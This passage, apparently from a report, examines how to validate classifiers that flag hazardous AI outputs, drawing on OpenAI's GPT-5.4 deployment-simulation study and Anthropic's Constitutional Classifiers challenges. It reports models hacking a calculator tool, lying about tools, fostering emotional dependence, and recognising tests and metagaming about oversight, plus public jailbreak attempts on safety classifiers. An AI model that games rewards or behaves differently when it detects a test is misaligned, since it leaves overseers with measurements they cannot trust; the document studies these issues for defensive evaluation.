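| 6 March | Better in 11 of 20 categories, *p* = 0.642 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.135 |
| 20 April | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.199 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.657 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

In this table, *p* is the chance of an average score at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. The researchers calculated it by reversing the sign of the difference in every possible combination of the nine categories, which gives 512 combinations. In April, three of these favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result, and after the corrections, 24 did.

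The results never supported the first hypothesis. The April forecasts had a slightly better average score than GPT-5.2's rates, but only because of the copying mistake, which put one wrong number in a registered file. Entering the two figures for fabricated facts into the formula shows that GPT-5.2's rates would have had the better average without the mistake.

The second hypothesis has a *p* of 0.047, which would normally count as significant, but the researchers write that the result "should not be described as confirmatory" because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They registered the forecasts behind the April figure of 0.006 before seeing any outcomes, but that figure comes from comparing the simulation with estimates they had miscalculated. Without the earlier versions, readers would see only the 0.047 and have little reason to doubt it.

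### How much the April revision mattered

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety document dated 5 March, contains an early set of simulated rates. These may differ from the forecasts registered the next day, but they give an idea of what the simulation showed before the researchers improved it. The card's figures gave the right direction of change in four of the nine categories that have Challenging Prompts, and the April forecasts did so in seven. Four of the nine rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Among those, the card's figures gave the right direction for one, and the April forecasts for all four.

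Part of the gap may come from differences in measurement. GPT-5.2's rate of sexual content is about 60 per 100,000 in the card but 89 in the later paper. Some of the predicted changes were also small enough to be noise. Still, the April forecasts were clearly better than the earlier figures, which were the only ones available when OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model.

OpenAI concluded in the card that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour. After the release, the rate of lying about tools was more than three times GPT-5.2's, and the rate of replies that encouraged emotional dependence rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. Nobody can say whether those increases contradict the conclusion, because OpenAI didn't state beforehand how large an increase would count as "very significant".

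Shorter accounts of the study leave out much of this history. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" but doesn't mention the April revision. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says in its key points that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time, but that figure comes from a small, selected group of comparisons.

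### The comparison with prompts that had caused trouble before

The researchers compared three pairs of successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the nine categories that have Challenging Prompts, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes, or 92%, while the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

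Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The researchers made the other nine predictions retrospectively, for models already in use. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six failures were ties rather than wrong predictions, because no model gave a disallowed reply to any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

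Choosing cases by how much the rate changed also makes another of the paper's comparisons look better. In 11 categories, GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation's forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in eight of them. But GPT-5.2's rate is, by definition, off by at least that factor in all 11. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories, and nobody knows before a release which group a category will fall into.

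The Challenging Prompts still had serious weaknesses as a guide to real use. GPT-5.4 gave no disallowed replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation had forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4, about 16 times the estimate from the prompts. Every model scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, while the real rate for extremism rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI warns in the system card that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use.

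One likely reason is that the prompts come from cases where earlier models failed. A new model may handle those prompts better, whether or not developers trained it to, but that doesn't show how it will respond to other prompts. Red-team data have the same limitation. A context classifier trained on an old model's failures may recognise those situations well but miss the ones in which the new model fails.

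This evidence is indirect, because the study compared rates rather than classifiers. Data that give a poor estimate of how often a model misbehaves can still help a classifier learn which contexts are riskier. The researchers also estimated real rates from the Challenging Prompts crudely, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the results for only three earlier models. A better method might have produced more accurate estimates from the same prompts.

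### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The paper acknowledges that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method, although OpenAI puts the median error across all forecasts at a factor of 1.5.

To find the cause of the error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations inside the simulation. Most of the error remained even without the old conversations, so the main cause was a difference between the simulation and the real service. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. With a perfect simulation of the real service, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

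A context classifier could fail in the same way. If a test uses the right prompt but a slightly different browser, the model may behave differently, and the classifier would then be predicting the behaviour of a system that nobody uses. Before locking the classifier, a developer can check for this by replaying recent real conversations in the test software, with the same model, and comparing the rates of hazardous output.

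Reproducing the context is harder when a model acts as an agent, since one task can involve hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 had also invented the responses, so a different judge might still have been able to tell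 the runs apart.

### Whether the model could tell that it was in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so a classifier that passes that test may not work in real use. The researchers measured this with GPT-5.2 by comparing real conversations, simulated conversations and conventional tests of safety and ability.

They first asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to read each transcript and decide whether it came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional test transcripts as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

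That experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not think about it unprompted. The researchers therefore searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for two signs of awareness. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), it stated that it was being tested for alignment 1.2% to 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. It also reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or judging it, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

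Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a later study in which models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for ranking models, because those that did better on them tended to do better in real use. But a context classifier has to predict what a model does in a particular context, so a gap between tests and real use matters in either direction. Using prompts from real conversations avoids most of this problem. Evaluators who have to write their own prompts can check them with the researchers' first experiment, by asking a model to tell them apart from real ones before locking the test set.

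### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. The strength of that result depends on how good the audit was at detecting such behaviour.

The researchers assumed that the audit would find every new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance that the audit would miss at least one is at most 5%. The 0.003% threshold comes from this calculation.

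The calculation accounts for the chance that a behaviour appears too rarely in the sample, but not for the chance that the audit overlooks it. If the audit recognised only 80% of the new behaviours that appeared ten times or more, each would have about a 20% chance of being missed. The evidence that the audit does better, which the researchers call "limited positive evidence", comes from one behaviour. When they ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which OpenAI hadn't been tracking when that model came out. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was probably among the easiest to find.

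They could have measured the audit's sensitivity directly by planting examples of invented misbehaviour at different rates and counting how many the audit found. A developer who claims that a context classifier covers every important hazard needs a similar check, because a classifier can't learn to predict a hazard that nobody has defined.

The method also can't find very rare failures before a release. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends continuing red teaming for such cases. Some forecasts were close to that limit. If the researchers used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 came from only two or three replies.

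### Repeating the study and adding a classifier

Outside evaluators can't repeat the study exactly because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. The researchers tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI says in a separate post that its researchers wanted a representative sample, not the small sets of difficult prompts that others have built from WildChat. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 63.9% of the time. That may be accurate enough to compare models roughly, but not to confirm that a classifier meets a precise pass mark.

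OpenAI could use the same design to test a context classifier. It would lock the classifier along with the graders, run it on each conversation up to the last user message, and compare its flags with the graders' labels for the replies. In the GPT-5.4 sample, the grader labelled about 111 replies as help with violent wrongdoing, which is enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 7 percentage points. For extremism, with about 32 replies, the margin would be about 14 points.

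People would still need to check the grader's verdicts, as in any test of rare hazards. Each real conversation also supplies only one reply, so a plan that defines a hazardous context by ten runs, as in the earlier example, would need nine more replies to the same message from the same model version with the same tools.

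## How long a confirmation holds: amendments, new versions and changed use

A confirmed result holds for one classifier, one grader, one tested model and one kind of use. Any of the four can change, sometimes before the evaluation ends. After each change, the developer must decide whether the result still holds, needs a smaller check or no longer applies.

### Changing the plan partway through

Until someone sees the results, the evaluators can change almost anything in the plan, as long as they date the change, give the reason and keep the old version on record. OpenAI's researchers did this when they replaced their GPT-5.4 forecasts a day before looking at the outcomes. People who don't know how a test is going can't adjust the plan to get a pass. But an engineer who has noticed that most of the hazardous outputs come from unflagged contexts knows roughly how the test is going, even if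 nobody has calculated the sensitivity, and should have no say in the change.

If the evaluators find a problem after the results are out, they should still run the registered analysis, report the changed analysis next to it and label the changed one exploratory. They should also state whether they found the problem in a scheduled check or went looking for it because the score was low.

| Problem | If nobody has seen the results | If someone has seen the results |
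|---|---|---|
| A bug in the software | Fix it, register the new hash and repeat the rehearsal | Report the results with and without the bug |
| A hazard missing from the definition | Add it with its own pass mark, or save it for the next evaluation | Leave it out of the verdict, describe it in the report and register it for the next evaluation |
| A faulty grader | Repair it, check it against human labels again and grade every output afresh | Regrade every output and report both sets of labels |

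Correcting a bug or a faulty grader late should be able to revoke a classifier's pass but not grant one. Suppose the lower limit on sensitivity has to exceed 60%, and the registered analysis puts it at 52%. The team then discovers that the software cut off long contexts, and the corrected limit is 71%. The classifier may well be good enough, but it hasn't passed, and the next plan should test the repaired version on new contexts. If the registered analysis had instead given 71% and the correction 52%, the developer should withdraw the claim.

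Counting a new hazard can raise or lower the result. If a classifier flagged 270 of 300 hazardous contexts and graders then notice 30 cases of a harm nobody had defined, including them could lower its sensitivity from 90% to 82% or raise it to 91%, depending on how many of the 30 it flagged. Anyone who knows how many it flagged can't decide neutrally whether to include them. If the new harm is serious, the developer should still restrict the model immediately, because the rule applies only to the verdict on the classifier.

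A grading fault became known in February 2025, after Anthropic had invited the public to try to get past classifiers that block information about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the language model that graded the attempts had refused to grade about 1% of them, and 10% of those on one of the eight questions. The company disclosed this and estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. It then regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one question short of the end. Regrading only those submissions was reasonable for deciding who had won a prize, but it wouldn't be enough for measuring a rate. In the earlier worked example, only 0.15% of contexts were hazardous, so wrong labels on 0.26% of all contexts could outnumber the hazardous ones.

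### How a test set wears out

Suppose a classifier misses 20 contexts and fails its evaluation. The developer writes a new rule for each one and runs the same test again. The classifier now catches all 20, but the new rules may catch nothing else.

Hiding the contexts and releasing only scores slows this down but doesn't stop it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, demonstrated the problem by generating 10,000 random variables and random labels for 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. A simulated analyst looked for variables that matched the labels in the training set, kept those that also matched in the held-out set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scored 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst had used the held-out set only to check variables one at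 a time, but these checks let through variables that matched by chance, and a correlation of just 0.015 in each of 500 variables is enough to produce a score of 63%.

Ordinary reuse is often less harmful. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites studies in which image classifiers' accuracy changed on new test images but their ranking mostly stayed the same. It also cites a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers mainly react when a model clearly beats the previous best, so they learn little from most tests.

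This is only somewhat reassuring for a context classifier, because a pass mark applies to the score itself, not to how versions rank. A context classifier also has several scores, such as its specificity and its sensitivity to each hazard, so many versions can each be the best on at least one score. Allouah and Duchi tested how much that matters by attacking four benchmarks for language models. Their attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two models and used the feedback to build a final entry. When the attacker could see only average scores that set a new record, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When the attacker could see the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi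 leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

### Reusing a test set safely, or buying a new one

Dwork and colleagues proposed a method, called Thresholdout, for using one held-out set many times. Software controls all access to the held-out data:

1. The analyst builds a classifier on the training data, which stay open, and asks a question with a numerical answer, such as what share of hazardous contexts it flags.
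2. The software calculates the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. It compares the gap between the two answers with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, the software returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
5. If the gap is above the threshold, the software returns the held-out answer with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
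6. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. Here it limits how much the analyst can learn about any single held-out case, which makes it hard to fit a classifier to those cases. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from overfitting to the held-out set and reported its accuracy to within about 4 points.

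The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin of the truth, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, while the number that use up the budget can grow roughly with the square of that size.

The guarantee requires about 5.5 million held-out cases to answer 100 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, according to the formula in the team's longer paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). If the questions are about sensitivity, all 5.5 million cases have to be hazardous contexts. The alternative is to collect new data for every question. The team notes in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the amount of data needed then rises in proportion to the number of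 questions, but a standard formula puts it at about 1,660 cases per question, or 166,000 for all 100. On these figures, collecting new data takes fewer cases for up to about 3,250 questions. The formulas assume the worst case, and Thresholdout may work with far less data, as it did in the experiment with 10,000 held-out cases, but a developer who counts on that gives up the guarantee.

Red-team data would also use up the budget quickly. The software counts any large gap between the training and held-out answers against the budget, whatever the cause. If the training data come from red teaming and the held-out data from expected use, the answers will often differ even when the developer has not overfitted.

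An evaluator can protect the test set further by releasing only a yes or no. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed such a method for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. The evaluator compares each proposed version with the current one on the same test set and reveals only whether the new version replaces the old. Since each decision reveals a little about the test set, later versions need stronger evidence. With one proposal per round and a total risk of 5%, the chance of error that the evaluator allows in round *t*, after *p* replacements, is

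0.05 / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *C*]

where *C* is the number of ways that *p* replacements could have fallen among the earlier rounds. The allowance is 1.25% in the first round and about 0.00003% in the tenth round after three replacements. Suppose half the allowance goes to the test itself (the rest goes to estimating the size of the improvement), and the two versions disagree on 100 cases. The new version has to be right on 63 of them in the first round and on 76 in the tenth.

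Sun and colleagues tried this for 200 rounds at a time on a task of classifying forest cover. Their method accepted no false improvements, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were false improvements. Its final systems performed almost as well as the best of the others. But the guarantee lapses as soon as the developer sees which hazards a version missed, which the developer needs to know to improve the classifier. The method also shows only that each version beats the last, not that any version meets a pass mark.

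Methods like these make most sense where new data are very hard to get. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops some for small samples in medicine, where labelled data are scarce. A developer of context classifiers who needs a few confirmatory tests a year should usually buy new contexts, and can then study every miss. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses obscure programming languages, has a schedule worth copying. Its team has promised a new private set of at least 40 problems every six months from 1 November 2026, all written after the refresh date. They plan to publish one combined score for the public and private problems, but a confirmatory evaluation should report the new contexts separately, because developers can tune a classifier to the public ones.

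### New versions of the classifier

Readers can easily mistake a test of an older version for a test of a new one. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had several versions, with different tests. Unlike a context classifier, they also read the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version listed in the table.

| Version | Tests by people | Other tests |
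|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions, and none found it | Anthropic found that it refused too many harmless requests |
| Updated version, February 2025 | None in the original results | 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations |
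| Successor, January 2026 | In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a method that gave fully detailed answers to all eight questions | It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run |

The prototype went through 3,000 hours of testing and the updated version had the low refusal rate, so combining the two results would describe a system that nobody had tested. Anthropic reported them separately and claimed only that the updated version was similarly robust on synthetic attacks. In a later public challenge, one of 339 experienced participants found a method that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement which version the challenge used. The challenge had different questions and gave participants immediate feedback from the grader, so the result doesn't show that the later classifiers were weaker than the prototype.

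While developing the successor, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack several designs. They changed the guarded model, the questions and the rewards between designs, which makes it harder to tell how much of any difference in results came from the classifiers. They argue that changing the guarded model probably mattered little.

A bridging study avoids this difficulty by running the old and new versions on the same new contexts. If only the classifier has changed, both versions see the same outputs from the tested model. Their sensitivity can differ only because of contexts that one version flags and the other doesn't, so the evaluators need to grade only those. Suppose they use 100,000 contexts from expected use, of which about 150 are hazardous, and the two versions disagree on 300. They grade the 300 and find that the new version catches four hazards the old one missed and misses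 nine the old one caught. Its sensitivity has fallen by about 3 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 1. If the plan allows a loss of at most 5 points, the evaluators haven't shown that the new version is good enough.

Each new version should be compared with the version that passed the full evaluation, not just with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise ten losses of 3 points could add up to 30 points even though each was within the limit. If the grader changes, both graders can label the same saved outputs, and people can settle the disagreements without seeing the classifier's flags.

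### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device that uses AI before they happen, if the maker includes a predetermined change control plan in its application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

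A plan for a context classifier could allow monthly retraining on new red-team data, provided the inputs and the rule for choosing the cut-off stayed the same. Each new version would undergo a bridging study on new contexts, and the developer would return to the old version if the new one failed. A new hazard or a new tested model would fall outside the plan and require a full evaluation.

Such a plan avoids repeated reviews, but the developer still has to test every version. The medical arrangement also relies on a regulator that can reject a vague plan. A developer who registers its own plan has no regulator to do this, so an outside evaluator should approve the plan first.

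Devices built on another company's model are harder to cover, because that model can change without any action by the device maker. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, under the paper's ideas, monitoring may have to include the underlying model as well as the device maker's own. The paper sets no requirements, and the FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

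### A new model or a new kind of use

Replacing the tested model voids the result, even if the new model is safer. Suppose the old model produces hazardous outputs in 100 contexts and the classifier flags 80 of them. The new model produces safe outputs in 40 of the flagged contexts but hazardous ones in 20 new contexts that the classifier doesn't flag. It has only 80 hazardous contexts, but the classifier flags just 40 of them, so the classifier's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%. The hazardous contexts can plausibly differ a lot between models, since Mishra and colleagues found that few prompts led all seven of their models to respond harmfully.

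Any update to the model's weights should count as a new model. A new system prompt or a different randomness setting is a smaller change, but it can also change which contexts produce hazardous outputs. A bridging study takes more work here than when only the classifier changes, because the new model's outputs need their own labels, including a large sample from the unflagged contexts. The developer can first rerun a few hundred old contexts as a screen. A bad result shows that the confirmation no longer holds, but passing the screen can't replace the full evaluation.

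The result can also stop applying when the classifier and the model stay the same but their use changes. Overall sensitivity depends on the mix of hazards, as it does when red-team and ordinary contexts are pooled. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hazards in ordinary chat and 50% of those involving tools. If 5% of hazards involve tools, its overall sensitivity is 88%. If the company promotes the tools and the share rises to half, overall sensitivity falls to 70%.

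Evaluators who reported the two figures separately can recalculate the average. They can't do that for a language, tool or type of user that the test didn't include, so the claim doesn't extend to it. For example, a test in English doesn't measure how the classifier performs in Portuguese, and a test with adult office workers doesn't measure how it performs in a homework app. The registered plan should therefore list the languages, tools and types of user it covers.

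Use can also change gradually. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2022) compares two ways of evaluating medical prediction models: training on records from the whole period, and training only on records up to a chosen date and testing on later ones, as would happen in real use. Models evaluated the first way mostly scored higher than any that a hospital could have deployed at the time. Evaluators of a context classifier should therefore draw their contexts from the most recent period and give the result an expiry date.

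Between evaluations, the developer can track the share of contexts that the classifier flags, which takes almost no effort. If it flagged 2% in the evaluation and flags 4% three months later, the contexts have probably changed. They can also change while the share stays steady, so the developer should also have graders check a small random sample of unflagged contexts each month. People may also adapt to a classifier that stays the same, so the evaluation result can go out of date even if nobody changes the system.

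### When the model recognises the test

Locking the classifier restricts what developers and evaluators can do, but the model being tested may still behave differently if it recognises the test. GPT-5.2 could recognise tests in OpenAI's experiments.

This can distort the classifier's score in either direction. Suppose 100 contexts lead to hazardous outputs in real use and the classifier flags 80 of them. If the model behaves well during the test in 15 of the 20 unflagged contexts, the grader finds only 85 hazards, and the measured sensitivity is 94% instead of 80%. If the model instead behaves well in 40 of the flagged contexts, the grader finds 60 hazards, of which the classifier flagged 40, and the measured sensitivity is 67%. The grader labels every output correctly in both cases, and repeating the locked test would probably give the same wrong figure.

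After release, evaluators can check a confirmation most directly by applying the same locked classifier and grader to a random sample of real conversations. If the hazards appear in different places than they did in the test, the developer should withdraw the earlier result. A confirmation made before release is therefore provisional, however carefully the evaluators locked the classifier.

### Whether locking is too slow

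OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by about three months. If a model is in service for twelve weeks and the evaluation takes six, half that time passes before anyone knows whether the classifier works. Meanwhile, the developer may have built a better classifier, and holding it back for the experiment would leave users less safe. Anthropic presents being able to adapt its classifiers quickly to new attacks as an advantage of the method.

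Locking fixes only the version that the claim is about. While the evaluators test version 1.0, the developer can build version 1.1 and even deploy it if it seems better, but can't present version 1.0's result as evidence for version 1.1. During its seven-day public challenge, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that everyone attacked the same system, although it says that in real use it could update them if it found a weakness.

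Much of the preparation can also be reused when the model changes. The developer can keep the definition of harm, the software and most of the plan, but has to measure the grader's error rates again on the new model's outputs. If the evaluators have a stock of unused contexts and early access to the model, they can run and grade much of the evaluation before release.

The objection remains harder to answer for the strongest claims. In the earlier calculation, showing a sensitivity of at least 90% took about 26,000 graded contexts with no misses. If people have to do much of that grading, the company may replace the model before they finish, and the developer will never have had grounds to tell its users that the unflagged contexts are safe.
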